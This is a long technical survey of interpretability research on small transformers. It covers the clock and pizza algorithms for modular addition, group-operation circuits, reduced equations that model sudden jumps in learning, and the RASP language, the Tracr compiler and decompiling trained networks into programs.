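The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the centre and its direction is hard to read. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, but with frequency 1 the pizza algorithm gives the right answer a score of 0.901 for the first pair and only 0.223 for the second. Adding frequency 2 corrects this because it puts 6 and 3 close together on its circle. It adds 0.901 to the right answer's score, bringing it to 1.12, compared with 0.36 for the next-highest answer. Using several frequencies therefore has an additional benefit in the pizza algorithm.

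The two formulas are reference predictors, and they differ in ways that researchers can measure. Zhong and colleagues compared one typical network of each kind:

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of small changes to the two embeddings | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Independence of the right answer's score from $a-b$ (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

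The pizza algorithm predicts the high similarity in the first row because it adds the embeddings first. When the researchers kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. As attention grew stronger, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which made up 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and at most 12 per cent of the deeper ones. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, arrangements that Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

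These results did not refute the 2023 analysis, which studied a network with ordinary attention. The clock formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in that network's scores, whereas it could have explained only about 81 per cent ($8/\pi^2$) if the network had followed the pizza formula exactly. But circular embeddings and a few key frequencies turned out to occur with both algorithms, so they no longer counted as evidence for the clock over the pizza.

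### How neurons combine their votes

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling by running the MLP on every possible input, but did not explain how its neurons produced it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) interpreted the MLP's computation as numerical integration. Each neuron applies its ReLU to a wave with a different starting point (phase), and the sum over neurons approximates an integral over all phases.

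He and colleagues gave a related account of a network without attention that they trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron used a single frequency, and the phase of its output wave was twice that of its input wave. Each neuron's output contains unwanted terms that depend on its phase. When the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, these terms cancel and the part that favours the right answer remains.

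Some errors survive the cancellation. He and colleagues proved that if neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and all frequencies contribute equally, the score of answer $j$ for the sum $x+y$ is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[j = x+y] + \frac{p}{4}\,[j = 2x] + \frac{p}{4}\,[j = 2y],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer gets 2.5. The answers 3 and 1, which are 5 + 5 and 4 + 4 modulo 7, get 0.75, and the rest get −1. The false peaks come from a factor of $\cos^2(w(x-y)/2)$, which resembles the extra factor in the pizza formula.

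The theory uses squares, but the trained network used ReLUs. To test whether the difference matters, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with squares or absolute values, which treat $x$ and $-x$ alike. It fell to about 4 per cent, roughly chance, with $x$ or $x^3$, which change sign when $x$ does. A ReLU equals $(x+|x|)/2$, and evenly spread phases cancel the $x$ part. These results are good evidence that the network depends on the $|x|$ part, and they fill much of the gap the fitted formulas left.

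### Shuffles and other groups

Addition modulo $p$ is one example of a group operation. A group is a set of actions that one can combine and undo, such as rotations or the shuffles of five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such operations in the same way. The network represents each action as a matrix $\rho$, multiplies the matrices for $x$ and $y$, and scores a candidate $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

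$$\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}.$$

The trace is largest when $z$ is the correct combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on shuffles of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that act as simple tests on the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the first object to third place. The set of shuffles that pass one of these tests is a coset. If the combined shuffle passes, the neuron is nearly inactive. If it fails, the neuron raises the scores of all the shuffles that fail the same test. Together, many such tests identify the answer.

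Both groups had described real properties of the neurons, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed how these properties fit together. In its main example, shuffles of five objects, each matrix shuffles five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. A neuron's input weights depend on where the matrix sends one of these vectors. The weights are a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are the same for all shuffles that send the vector to the same place, as Stander and colleagues found. The full circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors.

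This account also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the common type needs only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer type needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To test their explanation, they used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks trained on five objects. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as checking every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee above zero for any of them. But the new explanation also gave no useful guarantee for about half the networks, many of which lacked some of the structure it requires.

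Stander and colleagues supported their coset account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and the results still fit the coset account. The interventions could have exposed a wrong explanation, but their results were only weak evidence that the network Stander and colleagues studied uses cosets.

A different mistake had made modular multiplication look harder to explain than addition. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on multiplication used almost every frequency, and concluded that these networks had learned a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3. Here $5 = 3^5$ and $4 = 3^4$, so 5 × 4 is $3^9$. Powers of 3 repeat every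 six steps, so $3^9$ equals $3^3$, or 6. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, they form circles with a few frequencies, as they do for addition, and the network multiplies by adding exponents.

### Where the accounts conflict

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 determine its remainder modulo 6. A prime modulus has no such factors, but each frequency can still narrow down the answer. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequency 1 favours 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 favours 5, 2 and 6, which are neighbours on the circle for that frequency. Only 2, the correct answer, is in both sets.

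This description could fit almost any correct algorithm that combines several frequencies, so its more specific predictions are a better test. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, with four random frequencies modulo 113, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of beating every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically in trained MLPs and in transformers with both kinds of attention. Modulo 66, networks also more often learned frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the sets of favoured answers are exact. The theory does not explain why MLPs with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, or why adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduces this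 to a handful.

At this level, the clock and the pizza are compatible, but they make different predictions about any particular network, and researchers disagree about which predictions are right. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not arise in practice. They re-examined the inputs to the neurons of the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, one frequency at a time. The inputs formed a filled disc, as the averages in the pizza algorithm do, rather than a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks with ordinary attention also closely resembled those with constant attention.

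Part of the disagreement comes from where the researchers measured. Nanda and colleagues found products of sines and cosines in the neurons' activity after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues found simple sums before it. Both findings can be true, because a ReLU applied to $\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)$ creates product terms.

The claim that the clock never arises goes further than the evidence, though. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive terms that depend on $a+b$, so attention supplies some of the products. Their comparison also found a large difference between the two designs on the first test in the table above, although their results overlapped. And the 2023 network's scores fit the clock formula too well for a pure pizza. Ordinary attention probably produces a mixture of clock and pizza, a possibility that Zhong and colleagues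 had raised. The clock remains the usual description of Nanda's network, for example in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which adapts the task to study how a model shares computation between languages.

All these accounts describe networks that use waves, but they do not explain why training produces them. According to He and colleagues, every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training. The frequency that wins tends to start strongest and have the best-aligned input and output phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the study of this process to every finite group. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that an analysis that begins by splitting the weights into waves has already assumed that waves are relevant. It tries instead to derive them from the statistics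 of the training data.

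## Small equations that imitate training

Examining a finished network can show which strategy it learned, but not why the strategy appeared when it did. Accuracy often stays flat for a long time and then jumps. To study what causes the jump, researchers can reduce the network to a few equations, with one adjustable number for each step of the mechanism they think the network uses. They then train those numbers by gradient descent and check which features of the real learning curve the equations reproduce.

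Guo and colleagues did this for the two-hop task. They took the method from Gautam Reddy, who simplified an induction head in 2023 and traced its sudden appearance to operations nested across layers.

### From guessing to following the chain

Each training prompt contained the shuffled links of five two-hop chains, followed by the starting item of one chain. Each chain's first link always came before its second. Guo and colleagues reassigned the symbols in every prompt, so the network could not memorise which ones belonged together.

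By about step 400 of training, the network was spreading its probability almost evenly over the five end items. Around step 800, it abruptly began to choose the right one, and soon did so almost perfectly. An even guess among all 30 symbols has a loss of 3.4 ($\ln 30$) and one among five has a loss of 1.6, so learning to narrow the guess to the five end items accounts for about half of the possible reduction in loss.

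To guess, the network only has to find the items that never appear to the left of an arrow. In layer 2, each right-hand item attends equally to all the left-hand items before it and stores a mixture of them. In layer 3, the final position attends equally to all the right-hand items. Each of these raises its own score and lowers the scores of the left-hand items it has stored. Take the prompt "A → B, D → E, B → C, E → F" and suppose, much as Guo and colleagues do in an illustration, that every contribution has the same size:

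| Right-hand item | Adds 1 to | Subtracts 1 from |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | A |
| E | E | A, D |
| C | C | A, D, B |
| F | F | A, D, B, E |

C and F each score 1. E scores 0, B scores −1, and the two starting items score even less. The network therefore splits its probability between C and F, whichever chain the question is about.

Guo and colleagues measured the real contributions with the "logit lens", which applies the network's output layer to an intermediate vector to see which tokens' scores it raises or lowers. At step 400, an end item's value vector raised the item's own score by 7.14 and lowered the scores of middle items earlier in the prompt by 1.55. It had almost no effect on middle items that came later, so the subtraction depends on the prompt and not on memorised symbols. One subtraction of 1.55 would not cancel a gain of about 7, but on this account every later right-hand item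 subtracts again.

After the jump, the network follows the chain, using what Guo and colleagues call the sequential query mechanism:

1. In layer 1, each right-hand item attends to the item on its left and stores it. The position of B now also holds A, and the position of C also holds B.
2. In layer 2, the final position, which holds the A from the question, attends to the position that has stored A. This is the position of B, and the head copies B to the final position.
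3. In layer 3, the final position uses B to find the position that has stored B. This is the position of C, which gives the answer.

In their main account, Guo and colleagues say layer 1 already copies the left-hand item during the guessing stage. But their attention maps for step 400 show layer 1 attending evenly to all earlier tokens, so this copying probably developed later.

### Three numbers for three steps

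The reduced model has one parameter for each step: $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. It rests on a simplified softmax. If one position has a score of $u$ and $M$ others have a score of zero, the first position receives the following share of the attention:

$$\tilde{S}(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}.$$

This share is small until $u$ approaches $\ln M$, where it reaches one half.

In layer 1, the score between an item and its left-hand neighbour is $\alpha$, so the item stores its neighbour with strength

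$$w_1 = \tilde{S}(\alpha, N).$$

In layer 2, the A at the final position has to match the A stored at the position of B. Guo and colleagues treat different symbols as perpendicular vectors of length one, so the strength of the match is simply $w_1$. Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives the score, and the final position receives B with strength

$$w_2 = \tilde{S}(\beta w_1, 2N).$$

In layer 3, the final position holds B with strength $w_2$ and the position of C holds it with strength $w_1$. The strength of the match is therefore $w_1 w_2$, and the attention to C is

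$$w_3 = \tilde{S}(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N).$$

The output gives C a score of $\xi w_3$ and every other symbol a score of zero, so the loss is

$$\text{Loss} = -\log \tilde{S}(\xi w_3, V).$$

Here $V$ is 30, the size of the vocabulary, and Guo and colleagues fixed $\xi$ at 30 as well.

The nesting produces the plateau. Putting $N = 23$, the length of a training sequence, into the equations and raising all three parameters together gives:

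| $\alpha = \beta = \gamma$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 98.0% |

The first three units of growth barely change the answer, and the fifth changes it from mostly wrong to almost always right. The counts of competing positions, 23 and 46, are rough because the whole sequence has only 23 tokens. Halving both counts moves the jump about one unit earlier but leaves its shape much the same.

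Gradient descent makes the plateau longer, because it changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. The effect of $\gamma$ is proportional to $w_1 w_2$, which is less than 0.001 when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero. The effects of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are proportional to $\gamma$, because a stored item is useless until layer 3 attends to it. Each parameter therefore grows slowly while the others are small, and they speed up one another's growth once all have grown a little.

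When Guo and colleagues trained the three parameters, the loss hardly changed for about 1,000 steps. Then all three parameters rose abruptly and the loss fell. The three-parameter model reproduced the real transformer's sudden drop in loss, but not its slow early improvement.

### Two mechanisms with the same equations

Guo and colleagues had hypothesized that the guessing mechanism causes the slow early improvement and that chain-following causes the jump. When they removed guessing from the reduced model, the slow improvement disappeared but the jump remained, so they regarded both hypotheses as validated.

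The researchers built the reduced model from a mechanism they had already seen in the transformer's attention maps. Its behaviour shows that chain-following is enough to produce a sudden drop, but something else could still have caused or hastened the drop in the transformer. The two drops came at about 1,000 and 800 steps, but this adds little support for a shared cause because the models used different optimisers, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0003, so their step counts are not comparable.

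Because of the value of $\xi$, the reduced model can turn attention to C into a high score for C from the outset. The transformer had to learn this, and the corresponding measurement rose from 0.01 at the start to 7.14 at step 400, during the guessing stage, and 11.50 at step 2000. Guessing may therefore have helped chain-following emerge by building an output step that both strategies use. The reduced model cannot be used to test this because it has that step from the beginning.

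The equations also fit a different algorithm. Guo and colleagues describe a "double induction head", based on the construction by Sanford and colleagues, that would solve the task in the same number of layers:

1. In layer 1, each right-hand item stores the item on its left, as before.
2. In layer 2, the position of C uses its stored B to find the earlier B, and copies the A stored there.
3. In layer 3, the A in the question finds the A now stored at the position of C.

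As before, the match in layer 2 has strength $w_1$. The position of C then holds A with strength $w_1 w_2$, so the match in layer 3 also has the same strength as before, $w_1 w_2$. Apart from small differences in the number of competing positions, the same three equations describe both algorithms. The reduced model therefore cannot explain why the transformer learned one and not the other, although Guo and colleagues built it partly for that purpose. The evidence that the transformer learned chain-following comes from the attention maps.

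Retraining the transformer with some of its attention blocked would test the causal claims more directly. In layer 2, chain-following needs only the final position to attend to other positions, while guessing needs the right-hand items to do so. Researchers could therefore stop every position except the final one from attending to other positions in that layer. If the slow improvement disappeared and the jump remained, that would be evidence from the transformer itself for both hypotheses, as long as layer 1 had not learned to guess instead.

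The opposite restriction would stop only the final position from attending to other positions in layer 2, which would make chain-following impossible. If accuracy still jumped to nearly 100 per cent, the jump would not require chain-following. The double induction head could still form under this restriction, so it would be the first alternative to look for.

### A prediction for Llama2-7B

Llama2-7B guesses between end items much as the toy transformer did at step 400. Guo and colleagues inferred that Llama2-7B was at a similar stage, just before the jump, and that a little training on the task would switch it to chain-following. Chain-following works with any number of distracting chains, so they predicted that a model trained with one distracting chain would also work with several.

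They fine-tuned Llama2-7B (trained it further) on 1,000 prompts, each containing the relevant chain and one distracting chain. Before fine-tuning, the model guessed whenever there were distracting chains. Afterwards, it gave the right answer with high probability on prompts with up to five chains, although its training prompts had only two.

A model that had learned a trick specific to two chains, such as a rule about where the right answer tends to appear, would probably have failed on five. The double induction head would generalise as Llama2-7B did, but so would any other method that uses the starting item. The test compares only the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, so it supports the prediction about behaviour but doesn't show that Llama2-7B has the toy transformer's circuit or that it learned the task in a sudden jump.

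Open models may not all be at the same stage. Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B when there was one distracting chain. With more distracting chains, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer a higher probability, while OLMo-7B gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues infer that the two stronger models are close to the jump. This is a guess, because a model trained on ordinary text may not pass through the same stages as one trained only on this task.

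### A race between memorising and looking up

Reduced models provide better evidence when they make predictions that researchers can test in the original network. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) presents a reduced model for a task that a network can solve with either of two strategies. The dataset contains $K$ items, each labelled +1 or −1. Each prompt lists 100 labelled items from the dataset and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can answer by looking up the label in the prompt or by memorising the labels of all $K$ items.

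A transformer with one attention layer and an MLP learned to memorise when trained on far fewer than about 10,000 items, and to look up the answer when trained on far more. Near that threshold, the random seed determined which strategy it learned, and runs rarely ended with a mixture.

The reduced model separates memorising from looking up. The MLP receives only the item in question, so it can only memorise. The attention head looks up the label in the prompt and has two parameters. The first, $\beta$, sets how strongly the head attends to the matching item, and the second, $w$, sets how much the label it finds affects the answer. The model adds the scores from the MLP and the head. With $N$ labelled items in the prompt, the matching item's share of the attention is $e^\beta/(e^\beta + N - 1)$, which has the same form as Guo and colleagues' simplified softmax.

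For the early part of training, Nguyen and Reddy derived

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^\beta - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w e^\beta.$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the MLP. Both $\beta$ and $w$ change slowly at first because $N$ is large, but as each grows, it speeds up the growth of the other.

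A simplified case shows how sudden the result is. Suppose that $w$ and $\beta$ start at zero, that $c_1$ stays constant, and that the $c_2$ term is negligible. Then $\beta = w^2/2$, and both parameters shoot up to infinity at time

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac{N}{c_1}.$$

With 100 labelled items, the matching one receives 1 per cent of the attention at the start. It receives 1.3 per cent halfway to $T$ and 3.8 per cent nine-tenths of the way there, so almost all the growth comes in the last tenth. The equations stop being accurate shortly before $T$, when the attention on the matching item is no longer small.

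The two strategies compete through $c_1$. As the MLP memorises more labels, $c_1$ falls, and the attention head learns more slowly because there are fewer errors left to correct. If the MLP memorises everything first, the head never learns to look anything up. A larger dataset takes longer to memorise, which gives the head more time to learn. The head hardly affects the MLP's memorisation in return, because looking up barely reduces the loss until the jump.

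According to Nguyen and Reddy, learning speed sets the threshold in their network, not capacity. This contradicts the rival explanation that networks look up answers when they run out of room to memorise, although capacity could set the threshold in a different design. Their network could keep memorising slowly after it had learned to look up labels. With long enough training, it lost the ability to look them up if the penalty on large weights was heavier for the attention head than for the MLP.

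The theory also explains the split between random seeds. The time before the jump depends exponentially on the starting values of the parameters, so it can differ greatly between two nearly identical networks. Near the threshold, one may learn to look up labels before its MLP has memorised them, while the other may not.

The equations also give a prediction about the prompt's labels that would be hard to guess without them. If the labels are random, the majority label is slightly more likely to be the right answer, because the item being asked about is one of the 100. This small advantage pushes $w$ up and starts the model learning to look up. If every prompt has exactly 50 labels of each kind, the push disappears, and the rate of change of $w$ becomes proportional to $e^\beta - 1$, which is zero at the start. Slightly positive starting values then lead to looking up, while slightly negative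 ones lead towards a different and possibly worse solution, in which the head attends less to the matching item and reverses the labels it finds. Reversing helps a little because 50 of the other 99 labels are wrong and 49 are right.

The reduced model reproduced the threshold, the sudden jump and the later loss of the lookup strategy. It assumes that the MLP and the head do separate jobs, but in the original transformer the MLP receives the head's output and could combine the two sources of information. Nguyen and Reddy therefore tested the theory's predictions in the original transformer too, and report that they held.

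### Predicting when the jump comes

Gibson and colleagues think a similar race between circuits sets the number of chains above which their Markov-chain networks generalise. Above that threshold, the time before the induction head appears does not depend on the number of chains, so the researchers could leave out memorisation and study the jump in the limit of infinitely many chains. Their reduced model, the symmetry-constrained attention-only transformer, keeps the attention layers but drops the MLPs. It also uses a symmetry in the task. The random procedure that generates the chains treats all ten states alike, so renaming the states should only rename the predictions.

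This symmetry reduces the number of quantities to track. An unrestricted table of interactions between ten states has 100 entries. If the table must stay the same under any renaming of the states, it has only two distinct values, one for a state paired with itself and one for a state paired with any other.

Gibson and colleagues used the simpler network to derive equations for how an induction head develops. The equations explain why it appears abruptly and identify two small biases that steer training towards it, much as the slight majority of correct labels did in Nguyen and Reddy's work. They also predict how the time before generalisation scales with training sequence length. Gibson and colleagues found that this relationship also held in a standard transformer, which has MLPs and no built-in symmetry.

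A scaling prediction is a harder test than matching the shape of one learning curve, because many sets of nested equations produce a plateau and a sudden drop. Researchers could test Guo and colleagues' equations in a similar way, since the equations include both prompt length and vocabulary size. Adding chains to the prompt should lengthen the plateau by an amount that researchers could calculate before retraining the transformer. Even a successful prediction would not show whether the transformer uses chain-following or the double induction head, because the equations for both would predict nearly the same delay.

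## Replacing parts of a transformer with readable programs

A reduced model runs separately from the transformer it imitates. Replacing one part of the transformer with a program tests an explanation more directly, but researchers first need a language whose operations a transformer can carry out.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts from two lists, the input tokens and their positions. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together move information between positions, as an attention head does. "Select" marks which positions each position should look at, and "aggregate" averages the values found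 there. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Given "xacx", the first line produces 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the 1s and 0s at those positions, which gives 1, ½, ⅓, ½. A transformer could do the same with one MLP followed by one attention head.

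A RASP program therefore implies how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the implied sizes on eight tasks, and the best run scored above 99.5 per cent on all but one. However, the attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task, counting how often each token occurs. A network trained to reverse its input matched the program in its second layer but seemed to compute the input's length differently. The sorting program needs two layers, but one-layer networks scored 99 per cent, apparently by counting how often each symbol in a small alphabet occurred. A RASP program shows that a transformer could use a particular strategy, but a trained one may use another.

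### Networks built to be readable

Two projects from 2023 avoided this uncertainty by controlling how the network was made. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. For the program above, it produces a network with a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the resulting fraction.

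Researchers can use compiled networks to check their interpretability methods because they know the algorithm in advance. If a method doesn't find `is_x` in this network, it has missed a variable that is certainly there. Even a method that finds it may fail on a trained network, because Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions and leaves out layer normalisation. Lindner and colleagues made their networks somewhat more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the variables into fewer dimensions. But a compiled network can't show which algorithm a transformer would have learned through training.

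Friedman, Wettig and Chen's *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trained transformers with restrictions that let them be converted into programs afterwards. Attention and internal values had to be discrete, and the outputs of different heads stayed separate instead of adding together. These networks can show whether training can find a readable solution to a task, but not what an ordinary transformer would learn.

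### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start with small GPT-2-style transformers that they trained in the usual way. They translate each whole network into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses softmax weights in place of yes-or-no selection, then remove as much of the program as they can.

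Because layers only add to the residual stream, the translation can treat the stream as a sum of pieces. Each piece comes from a token, a position or an MLP and has passed through a particular series of attention heads. D-RASP gives each piece its own variable. The score between a query and a key becomes a sum of interactions between pairs of pieces, each represented by a table of numbers. In the first layer, for example, one table lists how strongly every token attends to every other token. A network with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

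Layer normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on all the pieces at once, so the pieces can't be treated separately. Huang and colleagues remove this problem by replacing the divisor with a constant, which makes the operation linear. They prove that if this replacement leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network. In practice the replacement is approximate, and for some networks it changes the answers too much for the method to work.

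The exact program is usually far too long to read. With four heads per layer, each variable can skip the attention or pass through any one of the heads, and each result can then skip the MLP or pass through it. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with every layer, and the number of query–key interactions about a hundredfold. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer network translates into 56 lines and a four-layer network into 16,201,616.

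Huang and colleagues never write out the long version in full. They prune in stages, starting with whole connections between components and moving on to individual paths and query–key interactions. Each connection has a gate, and training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the original network's outputs small. A learned constant takes the place of whatever a closed gate removes. Pruning reduced both programs for the most frequent letter to the same three lines:

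1. Average all the tokens so far, giving each the same weight.
2. Use each letter's share as its score.
3. Apply a softmax.

The last stage replaces the remaining tables and MLPs with "primitives", simple named operations such as "attend to the previous position", "attend to the same token" and "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the output tables and 19 per cent of the MLP operations in the published programs. A person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps and sample inputs.

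Decompilation counts as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that counted in training, on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The networks trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the comparison covers lengths up to 150. This matters because simplified models can diverge from the original on new kinds of input. Huang and colleagues chose the threshold by common sense and took the shortest program that passed. The final, most readable version can fall below the threshold. Substituting primitives lowered the match from 92 to 80 per cent for one published program and from 94 to 86 per cent for another. Different networks trained on the same two tasks produced final programs that matched on at least 92 per cent of inputs.

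### The copying program

One network learned to copy a list in which no number appears twice. It has two layers with one head each, and its program consists entirely of primitives. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6 and the network has just written 14:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each position stores the token before it | The position of 23 holds 14, and the position of 6 holds 23 |
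| 2 | The current token looks for a position that has stored the same token | 14 selects the position of 23 |
| 3 | The head copies the token at that position | 23 |
| 4 | The output layer gives the copied token the highest score | The network writes 23 |

A special rule for the separator between the list and the copy makes the network start with the first number. When nothing is left to copy, a constant term favours the end-of-output marker.

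This is an induction head, the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found by hand in 2021. The library of primitives contained the two matching rules but not their combination, so the procedure had to combine them itself. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had already proposed a RASP program for this task, and Huang and colleagues confirmed that a trained network uses the mechanism expected from such work. Their program also describes the mechanism for lists of any length in the tested range, whereas a circuit diagram would need a separate connection for every position where the matching token might be.

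The mechanism fails if numbers repeat, because several positions can then store the same token. When only the pairs of neighbouring tokens were unique, a larger network learned to match the last two tokens instead of one. After 3,300 training steps, it did this by adding the scores of two separate matches. By the end of training, an MLP combined three tokens into one code and the network matched those codes. The internal procedure kept changing even though accuracy was almost the same at both points.

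### What a failed decompilation means

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* is also one of several papers that link short RASP programs to length generalization, the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than those in training. If a task has a short program, a transformer should be able to learn a solution that works at any length. Huang and colleagues tested whether networks that generalize this way contain such programs. They used algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the formal languages, the network had to predict which symbols could legally come next.

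| Networks | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, length-generalising | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, not generalising | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, length-generalising | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, not generalising | 3 | 0 |

The table uses the best-generalising network for each task. The link between generalising and being decompilable is strong, but Huang and colleagues found exceptions when they retrained networks with ten random seeds per task. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of the ten networks could be decompiled although none generalised. On the copying task with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

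Huang and colleagues think decompilation failed on non-generalising networks because those networks probably rely on tangled heuristics. They have some evidence for this, since most of the networks that failed to decompile still needed a large share of their connections even when they left layer normalisation untouched.

But a simple program may exist even when decompilation fails, as the results on nested brackets show. Decompiling the network for brackets up to four deep gave a very short program. It averages all the symbols so far, including a marker that appears once at the start. This gives each kind of symbol's share of the string, and the marker's share is the share of a single symbol. An MLP then allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share. It allows a closing bracket if the opening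 share is larger than the closing share, and it allows the string to end if the two are equal.

Changing the four to a three would give an equally simple program for brackets up to three deep. The network trained on that language scored 100 per cent at every length tested, but it did not decompile. The networks for depths of two, four and twelve all did. Decompilation failed at depth three because fixing the divisor in layer normalisation changed the network's answers. The network may use the simple program in a form that depends on layer normalisation, or it may do something else, and we can't determine which with this method. All five failures among the length-generalising formal languages involved layer normalisation. For one of the five languages, theory does predict that no program exists in a closely related dialect of RASP.

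Whether a network can be decompiled also depends on the range of inputs the program has to match. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on much longer inputs, and looked for programs that matched them only up to length 50. Three of the six then decompiled. They had failed the original test because a program also had to reproduce their erratic behaviour on long inputs. The other three still did not decompile, which is better evidence than the original failure that they work in a complicated way.

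### Attention heads as Python functions

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced only the attention patterns of individual heads and kept the weights that determine what each head copies. Such a program can describe which token a head attends to, such as the previous verb, but not what the head does with that token.

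They showed a language model examples of where a head attends in simple stories and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text. The language model had one chance to revise its function after seeing its best and worst predictions. Hayes and colleagues did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150. They scored each function by its overlap with the real attention weights:

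$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the real weight from position $i$ to position $j$ and $\hat A_{ij}$ is the predicted one. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, a function that predicts 1 for the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. It gets this fairly good score while missing the previous token altogether, which may be the part that matters.

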